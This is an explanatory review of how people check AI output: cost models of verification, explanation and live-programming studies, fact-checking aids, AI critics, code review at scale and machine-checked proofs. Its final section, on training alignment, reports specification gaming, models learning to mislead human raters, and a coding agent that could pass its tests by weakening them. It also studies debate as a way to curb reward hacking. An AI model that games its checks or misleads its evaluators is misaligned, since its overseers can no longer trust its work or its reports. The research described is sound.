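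Many users also lack the expertise to judge the output they asked for. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) quotes somebody who tried OpenAI's data-analysis tool and noticed "several logical mistakes that only an expert could have caught." It also describes a programming teacher whose confident students quickly accepted or rejected AI suggestions, while less confident ones got stuck trying to understand bad code.

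A third obstacle is that wrong output often looks right. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) points out that academic reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thinking. This did little harm while good writing took effort, but AI now makes every submission read well. Readers also know roughly what mistakes to expect from a colleague, but AI makes different kinds of mistakes.

Gordon and colleagues use "co-audit" for any tool that helps a person check a particular piece of AI output. They expect such tools to matter most when errors are hard to see and have serious consequences. For example, a faulty spreadsheet formula may be harmless in a rough exploration but catastrophic if a company bases a major decision on it.

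### How much checking is worthwhile?

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with its sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes. The second analyst saves 28 minutes more than the first but passes on two errors, so if each error takes up more than 14 minutes of somebody's time, the extra saving disappears.

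Lijo models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The longer the user checks, the less likely it is that an undiscovered error remains, so each extra minute is worth less. Another minute finds an error with a probability of roughly (chance that one remains) / κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes, where c is the cost of an error that gets through and R is the time needed to repair it. The user should therefore stop when the chance that an error remains has fallen to

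threshold = κ / (c − R)

Suppose an error takes 10 minutes to repair but costs 600 if it gets through. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. A tool that halves the search time also halves the threshold:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time, κ = 5 | Errors that get through | Best checking time, κ = 2.5 | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
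| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 7.9 min | 0.42% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 2.1 min | 0.42% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% | 0.4 min | 0.42% |

In this model, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that get through. It can also make people check for longer, as in the second row, because checking is more productive.

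Checking also limits how much time an AI can save. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, it said leading models could do the work roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper estimates that with GPT-5 the work would be only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster, after including the time an expert needs to review the output and redo what failed. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times.

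In the model, users are assumed to know how often the AI is wrong. If the AI makes an error in 10% of drafts but the user believes the figure is 1%, they will check each draft for less than a minute instead of 12, and about 8.5% of their drafts will go out with an error. The user saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the total time, including time spent dealing with errors, rises by about 33 minutes.

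Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer that compared AI-written briefs with company filings. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a mistake after review. The reviewer was a language model with explicit instructions about costs, so the result is weak evidence about people.

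An experiment that Lijo discusses provides similar evidence from human consultants, though it is harder to interpret. Consultants who used AI for a task chosen to be just beyond its ability finished faster than those without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have seen little reason to check carefully because mistakes had no serious consequences.

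### Checking a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people respond to how much effort checking takes. Across five experiments, 731 participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI, usually 80% accurate, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

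On small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. On large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which took much longer to solve by hand, people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong answers. Directions in words ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, probably because following them took so much effort.

Making the mistake more obvious helped further. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze than when they earned one cent.

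These results suggest that people who accept AI answers carelessly are partly choosing to save effort, and that designers can influence this choice. But the explanations in the experiment were unusually useful for checking, because every explanation of a wrong answer contained a visible mistake. A real AI can give a plausible argument for a wrong answer, and reading that argument may not help at all.

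### The dispute over explanations

Like the experiment by Kim and colleagues, many earlier studies found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Some researchers blame mental shortcuts. An explanation may make the AI seem trustworthy just by being there, or it may fix the AI's answer in people's minds before they have formed their own.

Another reason, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, is that checking many of those explanations took about as much work as doing the original task. In one study, people estimated the fat content of meals from photos, and the AI explained its estimate by listing ingredients, so checking the explanation meant making several more estimates.

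*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies and looked for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either did alone. The explanation clearly produced such an improvement in only five cases, the same five in which they judged that it allowed verification. In three others the pair also did better, but people did equally well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

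Highlighting a passage of text can help people check one AI answer but not another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer immediately. If it labels a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader learns what influenced the AI but not whether the reviewer liked the film, and in Fok and Weld's example the review ends by calling the film terrible.

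On this view, an explanation of a single decision doesn't need to describe what happened inside the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't add 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, but anyone can use that method to confirm that the answer is 95.

Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so hindsight may have made the pattern look neater than it is. An explanation can also let the user check only part of an answer. If the AI's path goes through a wall, the user can tell that the route is wrong, but not whether the chosen exit is. To check which exit is nearest, the user would need to see the shortest path to every exit.

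The arguments about effort and verifiability fit together well, since checking takes less effort when an explanation makes the answer easy to verify. Mental shortcuts probably still play a part, as they would help explain why length alone made explanations more convincing in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

### Running the code

Running a program shows what it does with a particular input, but the user still has to choose the input and notice if the result is wrong. Live programming reduces this work by showing the values of variables beside each line and updating them as the user edits the code.

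In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 programmers two tasks, each with five AI suggestions. Eight saw live values, while the other nine had to run the code themselves and add print commands to see anything else.

One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the suggestions was fully correct. Five of the eight people with live values noticed from those values that two pairs were tied. Only one person in the other group found the problem that way, and three people in that group submitted wrong code without realising it. One of those three had relied on a comment that wrongly said the code resolved ties alphabetically.

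The other task was to calculate statistics from a table of dog data. Three people without live values ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions worked. That made six failures across the two tasks, all in the group without live values, but with so few participants the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The evidence on effort is a little stronger. On the dog task, people with live values spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel of suggestions, compared with 30% for people without them, and reported less mental demand and frustration. On the letter-pair task, live values didn't reduce the workload. The researchers think this was because people still had to fix the bug after finding it, which was harder.

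Live values suit short programs that can run on a small example. They can't show whether code is well organised, which participants cared about more when they expected to reuse a program.

### Linking claims to evidence

A link to a source lets a reader check whether the source supports a claim, though not whether the source is right. Spreadsheets can similarly link a result to the data and calculations behind it. Gordon and colleagues describe ColDeco, a tool that splits an AI-written calculation into intermediate columns and groups together the rows the program handled the same way. In their example, a program that should combine the initials of people's first, middle and last names wrongly returns a missing value for some rows. ColDeco separates these rows from the ones with initials, so the user can look at one row from each group instead of reading the whole table.

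Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how much evidence helps people check facts. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Expert raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. Its verdict was correct for 87.7% of the sentences. People working without it were correct 75.1% of the time on average, or 80.6% when the researchers took the majority view of several people.

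The unaided people were more accurate than the AI, however, on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%). Using their majority verdicts for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues also tried ten forms of assistance on the difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they followed the AI too readily. Seeing only the search results and quotations helped them when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that people were right about 85% of the time on the difficult sentences.

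This is good evidence for showing sources without a verdict. But as people became better at checking facts, the sources stopped helping, and assistance that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. An interface that helps a beginner may therefore need to change as the user gains experience.

### Comparing alternatives

Showing two answers together can reveal a problem that neither reveals alone, because answers that disagree can't both be right. In the letter-pair task, two of the people who submitted wrong code had tested only one suggestion. If they had tested others, they would have seen different results for the same text and had a reason to look for the tie.

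Long answers are harder to compare than short ones. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes DxHF, an interface that breaks two answers into separate claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws lines between claims about the same thing. It is meant for people whose judgements help train a model, but somebody choosing between two pieces of medical advice could also use it.

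Comparison can also show whether an AI has combined two things as the user asked. Terry and colleagues suggest that when a user asks PromptPaint to blend two painting styles, it could also produce a picture in each style alone. The user could then see whether both styles are present in the blend. If the generator can't produce one of the styles alone, that would show the user why the blend failed.

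Agreement among several answers from the same model is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the answers may share a mistake. All five suggestions in the letter-pair task were wrong.

### Marking uncertainty

An interface can direct attention to the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a search tool that coloured measurements by the AI's confidence in them. The colours helped people spot incorrect information faster.

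This works only if the confidence score is reasonably accurate. Jain and colleagues calculated theirs by running the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measuring how many of the usable verdicts agreed. The fact-checker was wrong more often when its verdicts were split, but it could also be wrong when they agreed.

Having people check the sentences where the AI's confidence was low improved accuracy, but displaying that confidence beside the AI's verdict contributed to over-reliance. This suggests that confidence may be more useful for deciding what people should check than for advising them on what to believe. The gain from choosing sentences this way was small, at 1.6 percentage points, and may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

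### Asking a second AI to criticise the first

A critic can show the user where to look, but the user still has to decide whether the criticism is right. Asking an AI to check its own work is especially risky. Gordon and colleagues mention a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write a court filing and then asked it whether the cases it cited were real. ChatGPT said they were, and the judge fined the lawyer. Looking up a single case in a legal database would have been a better check.

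According to Jain and colleagues, a specialised critic called CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. If the critic is more accurate than the user, the user may mostly just approve its comments or wrongly reject some.

Recent trials in scientific reviewing are more encouraging. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. They judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. These comments are well worth reading, but an author would still have to identify the nearly one in five that were wrong.

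Adding more AI critics probably helps less than adding more people. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. An AI and a human did so 5.1% of the time, so adding one AI to a human panel contributes almost as distinct a view as adding another person.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors feedback on papers for two 2026 computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that would take more than an hour to fix. The figure is self-reported, but authors can usually tell whether a proof has a gap once someone points to it. A critic should help most when people can check the problems it points out in this way.

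*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents at another conference, AAAI, preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. They also complained that the AI reviews were too long and did a poor job of separating serious problems from minor ones. An AI critic with these flaws can add to the amount people have to check, which is already part of what makes checking hard.

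### When output doubles

The largest study of checking at work followed a software company that set out to double its output with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company's technology chief announced the target in June 2025, and developers reached it about ten months later:

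| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly changes per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. The researchers put its effect somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times the earlier output.

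Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. At the rates in the table, no person reviewed about 11 of every 100 changes before, compared with about 99 of every 310 after. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

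The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, which is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only if somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best solution. The measure misses security holes that nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain.

The company may have been right to review less if the AI's code was reliable and its AI reviewers caught most of the mistakes. But it may have accumulated problems that will appear later. Engineers could find out by examining a random sample of the changes that no person had reviewed. By Lijo's arithmetic, they would need to check 352 changes and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of the unreviewed changes contained one.

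## What does a machine-checked proof give someone who cannot follow it?

A machine-checked proof gives someone who can't follow it very strong grounds for believing the theorem, provided somebody has confirmed that the computer checked the right statement. It doesn't help them understand why the theorem is true. Verifying proofs without understanding them became common in mathematics in 2026, when AI systems produced proofs that computers could check much faster than people could understand them.

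### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. Terry and colleagues use its proof, which relied heavily on computer calculations, as an example of how hard verification can be. Twelve referees for the journal *Annals of Mathematics* worked on the proof for four years and then concluded that they couldn't certify it.

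Referees normally verify a proof by following it, so they check it and understand it at the same time. Thomas Hales separated checking from understanding by leading a project to rewrite one of his proofs as a formal proof, in which a computer checks every step against the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines.

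AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model had written in 11 days. The model followed a written account from 1995, according to *FLT* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena. People had therefore understood the argument for three decades before a computer checked it. In 2026, computers also checked several other proofs before people understood them.

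### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Lean is the proof checker most popular with mathematicians. Somebody writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether the author is a professor or an AI. But the kernel can't check whether the statement means what its author intended.

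In a later post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard's version leaves out "positive", and Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false. Nobody could prove it, and failed attempts would probably expose the mistake.

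A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for values of n that are multiples of 4, Lean would accept a proof, but Fermat settled that case himself in the 17th century. Formal specifications of software can fail in the same way, by requiring less than the user wants.

A reader can also assume that a check covers more than it does. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

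The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about a function that encodes the prime numbers, received a much more thorough check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the help of Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it on four grounds:

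1. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, which guards against a flaw in Lean itself.

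To rely on this result, someone has to understand a short statement, not 17 million lines. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, is harder to rely on. The company Axiom produced a machine-checked proof of it in October, but the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions, and he thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proved it.

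That evidence is probably better at revealing some mistakes than others. If a faulty definition removed a group from the list, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false and could not be proved. One that added an extra entry might go unnoticed. For a person deciding whether to trust a formal proof, the length of the statement can therefore matter more than the length of the proof.

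### A counterexample that fits on three lines

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture was that such a map must also be reversible as a whole.

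On 20 July 2026, Alpöge announced a map, found with the AI model Claude Fable, for which this fails. It turns x, y and z into

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. Anyone can check part of this by hand: w is 0 for the first input and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the example in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and noted that Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

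None of this explains why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls its existence an apparent "massive miracle". The determinant of a map like this could contain up to 1,329 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them must cancel, but the map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

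Tao's post, dated the day after the announcement, builds on a geometric explanation that others had already found. In this explanation, the map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to give a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, with the other two making up the quadratic. Three different inputs therefore give the same output. But after a small change to the input, one can still tell which factor was the linear one, so the map is locally reversible.

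The counterexample has a third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), that also gives (−1/4, 0, 0). The explanation gives a reason to expect three such inputs, which the formulas alone do not. But Tao had to confirm by calculation that the allowed pairs of polynomials form ordinary three-dimensional space, and had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different approach and explains which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not the numbers in front of them.

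### Using a theorem without following its proof

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials that take a string of 0s and 1s and return a value between 0 and 1. It holds that if the value varies enough, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it, however long the string is. In an example from PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the polynomial is

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

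Flipping x₄ changes f by 0.5, and no other bit can change it by more than 0.2.

The conjecture matters because a quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" to a question about a string is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the next, until the polynomial barely varies. It can then predict the quantum computer's answer for most strings. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis worked out this consequence years before anyone proved the conjecture.

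PSI, a startup, ran a research system on a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. Lean accepted the proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admitted not understanding the proof yet, but believed it because Lean had accepted it and human experts had understood it. Aaronson could still explain exactly what the theorem implies for quantum computing, because those implications don't depend on how the conjecture was proved.

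Other people misunderstood the implications. A computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The theorem rules out only exponential savings on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. It doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, which exploits a repeating pattern. An investor who sold shares in a quantum computing company because of that post would have made a mistake even though the theorem is correct. No proof checker can prevent this, because the error is in what people infer from the theorem.

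### How long understanding took

The human side of these cases moved at very different speeds:

| Result | Machine check | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026 | Written account available since 1995 |
| Jacobian counterexample | Day of the announcement | Tao's explanation a day later, with one step still puzzling |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | During the AI system's run | Exposition by four specialists within days of the announcement |
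| Riemann hypothesis | One day after release | No readable account by late November |

The specialists on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had a head start because they had proved a special case in August and had read and commented on PSI's proof before the announcement. The Riemann proof is far larger. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would be about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge's earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

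AI helped with some of this work. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian counterexample and confirm calculations. A blogger quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote that most of OpenAI's October papers were hard to read even for experts, but that Claude had produced a clearer proof of one result, the Unique Games Conjecture, at a colleague's request. But people still did much of the work on a result about fluid equations that Lean had checked. The mathematicians spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments, and one of them explained the key ideas to Tao (2026) by phone.

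However, a readable version of the proof needs its own check, because it has the same fidelity problem as surrogate processes. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results on fluids didn't correspond to the written proof. The theorem is proved, but someone who reads the written proof to learn why it holds may be studying a different argument, possibly one with a gap.

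### Is comprehension really the stronger requirement?

Terry and colleagues call comprehension a much stronger requirement than verification. That fits the Riemann hypothesis, but an argument can also make sense to its readers and be wrong. In 2019, as Aaronson recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof of the conjecture, then retracted it because another mathematician had found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. Lean would not have accepted a proof with such a gap. It seems better to treat verification and comprehension as separate kinds of help, since neither guarantees the other.

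Whether it is enough to know that a theorem is true depends on what the person wants to do. Many theorems in number theory begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now drop that condition without reading any of the proof's 17 million lines. Those who want to prove something new need the ideas in the proof. Tao (2026) worried that a mostly AI-generated solution to a famous problem about fluids could spoil the problem as a source of further advances, which were the main reason to work on it. The answer alone would change little for weather forecasters, who already know how to model the weather.

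*This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, including which steps needed new ideas. On this view, OpenAI's unpolished papers left others to finish the work. The complaint seems fair for mathematics, where explanation is much of the point, but a company that needs a proof only to confirm that its software is safe would have less reason to object.

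### Where there is no checker

Lean works because mathematicians can state a claim exactly and agree on which steps are valid. Questions in law, medicine and policy rarely meet both conditions, though parts of them may. Suppose a tenant asks an AI whether a landlord has ended the lease properly. If the lease requires 60 days' written notice, a program can count the days. But whether a text message qualifies as written notice may depend on how a court reads the law, and no program can settle that by applying fixed rules.

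An interface could check the dates and citations in such an answer and show clearly that the conclusion is still a judgement. A single "verified" label would encourage readers to assume that the whole answer had been checked, the same mistake they can make when Lean code covers only a corollary.

Medicine has long relied on a weaker way of checking that something works without understanding why. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but researchers didn't work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. A clinical trial can show that a drug works without explaining how. Unlike a proof, a trial gives an average for the people who took part. A doctor treating somebody unlike them, such as a pregnant patient, has to judge whether the result still applies, and knowing how the drug works can help.

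Policy is even harder to check, because a government can't introduce the same tax reform twice under identical conditions to compare the results, and voters may disagree about what counts as success. An AI could show that its budget arithmetic is right, but the budget figures also depend on assumptions about how people will respond to the tax.

### Is verification enough to act on?

Verification is enough when the verified statement answers the user's question and the user understands its conditions. A delivery company can rely on a proof that its route-planning program always finds the shortest route, even if nobody there can follow the proof. But the manager needs to know whether "shortest" means distance or time, and whether the proof assumes that every road is open.

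A machine-checked proof isn't enough when the user has to adapt the result or give reasons for it. Terry and colleagues mention Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts until detailed analysis showed it was excellent. Someone who only wanted to win could have copied the move, but a player who wanted to use the idea in another game would have needed the analysis. Similarly, a judge who refuses bail has to explain why to the defendant, and a computer check doesn't provide that explanation.

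Users can sometimes rely on someone else's understanding. Aaronson relied partly on specialists who had read the proof, as patients rely on doctors. In fields without a checker, this may be the best help available, but it works only if the specialist examines the AI's answer before approving it.

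## How does interactive alignment relate to aligning models by training?

Training sets a model's default behaviour for all users, while interactive alignment fits that behaviour to one person's task. Each of the three parts of interactive alignment has an inexact counterpart in research on training. Depending on what it rewards, training can also make a model's output easier or harder for users to check.

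### Who aligns what, and when

| | Aligning by training | Interactive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The developer, with human raters or an AI judge | The user and the AI system |
| When | Mostly before release | During use |
| Means | Rewards that change the model | Requests, examples, controls and checks |
| Standard | An objective meant to serve all users | One user's goal |
| Reach of a correction | Every later conversation | Usually the current task |

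Interactive alignment and training can't replace each other. Training can't teach a model that a particular user wants due dates in a TODO app, and if one user tells the model that its answers are too long, the next user may have to tell it again.

Vishwarupe and colleagues pair specification alignment with outer alignment and specification gaming, process alignment with debate and the supervision of reasoning, and evaluation alignment with scalable oversight. They consider the concerns in each pair related but not equivalent. Two of their other dimensions, keeping track of earlier turns and maintaining a shared understanding, have no clear counterpart in safety research, which they take as a sign that research on interaction adds something new.

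### Specification alignment and outer alignment

Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people want. Specification gaming is one result of choosing the wrong objective. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists several examples from earlier research. A boat in a video game earned points by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. A summarization model rewarded using an automatic score wrote barely readable summaries, and a model trained on upvotes from question-and-answer sites wrote long answers of lower quality.

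Vishwarupe and colleagues connect this to specification alignment by arguing that a good objective depends on finding out what people want instead of assuming it. That fits the TODO app well, because asking about due dates would supply missing information. The argument applies less well to the boat, since a clarifying question wouldn't have helped developers who presumably already knew they wanted it to play the game properly. Their problem was that the score measured that goal poorly.

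A training objective also has to work for people who want different things, and training optimizes for it far more strongly than a chatbot optimizes for a request. During training, a model produces a huge number of answers, and the training strengthens whatever scores well, so even a small flaw in the scoring can give the model a bad habit. When a chatbot misreads a request, it has usually made a one-off mistake that the user can correct in the next message.

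Coding agents make this difference smaller. An agent asked to make a set of tests pass may try many times and could succeed by making a test easier. The user's request then works much like a training objective, so the user needs some of a trainer's caution. For example, they could keep a few tests where the agent can't read or edit them.

### Process alignment and supervised reasoning

Process supervision rewards a model for correct steps in its reasoning, not only for a correct final answer. If a model makes two mistakes in a calculation that cancel out, rewarding only the final answer would reinforce both mistakes, while process supervision would penalise them. The steps can be judged by people or by automatic estimates, such as how often the model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step.

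Terry and colleagues expected this kind of training to make the reasoning more reliable, so that users could check an answer by following the steps. The study they cite found that process supervision improved the model's output, but that doesn't show that people could check it more easily. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) cautions that process supervision doesn't remove the need for an audit.

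The purposes also differ, since process supervision is about whether the steps are correct and process alignment is about whether the user accepts them. In Long and Chilton's flight example, every step the agent took could be a valid way to book the flight, even though it charged the wrong card. The user also needs some way to change the steps, which supervision during training doesn't provide.

Debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, seems to fit better under evaluation, where Terry and colleagues discuss it, than under process alignment, where Vishwarupe and colleagues put it in their mapping. The debaters only give the judge reasons to accept or reject an answer, and the judge can't use the debate to control how an AI does a task.

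### Evaluation alignment and scalable oversight

These two are the closest match because both try to help someone judge work they couldn't easily judge alone. The main difference is that in training the judgement becomes a reward, while a user relies on it to decide whether to run the code or send the report. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) draws this distinction when it tests debate mainly as a source of rewards for training and not as help for people.

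Which errors matter depends on whether judgements are used to train a model or to help a user check an answer. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. The majority of 101 such judgements would be right about 98% of the time, so a developer can average out random errors, but a user who makes only one judgement can't. If the judge always favours longer answers, however, more judgements won't help, and training will teach the model to write at length. A noisy method may therefore be good enough for training but not for a user, while a small, consistent bias may do more harm in training.

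Besides process supervision, Terry and colleagues expected two proposals from 2018, debate and recursive reward modelling, to produce AI whose output users can evaluate more easily. In recursive reward modelling, developers train AI assistants to help people evaluate parts of a task. For example, someone judging an AI-written novel might read summaries of what happens to each character instead of the whole book. DxHF, the interface that splits answers into separate claims, uses a similar idea on a much smaller scale.

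### Does debate help people judge?

Debate can help people judge an answer, but often not enough for them to rely on the result. The largest gains have come in tests whose design makes the alternative to debate look worse than an ordinary chatbot.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Others heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements.

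| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with several people's votes weighted | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first and last rows were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carries over to related questions, but the gain in the third row wasn't significant.

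Guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is a modest result. The single adviser was also unusual because the researchers assigned it the false statement as often as the true one, whereas a normal chatbot generally gives the answer it rates most likely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that its authors knew of no public test with human judges in which an oversight method beat simply consulting a modern model that was free to choose its answer, and the experiment by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test either.

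Earlier results were mixed too. According to the review by Carro and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Accuracy improved by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% among sceptics, who needed the help more.

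AI judges are no more consistent. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall wasn't quite statistically significant.

Debate may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the simpler version, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

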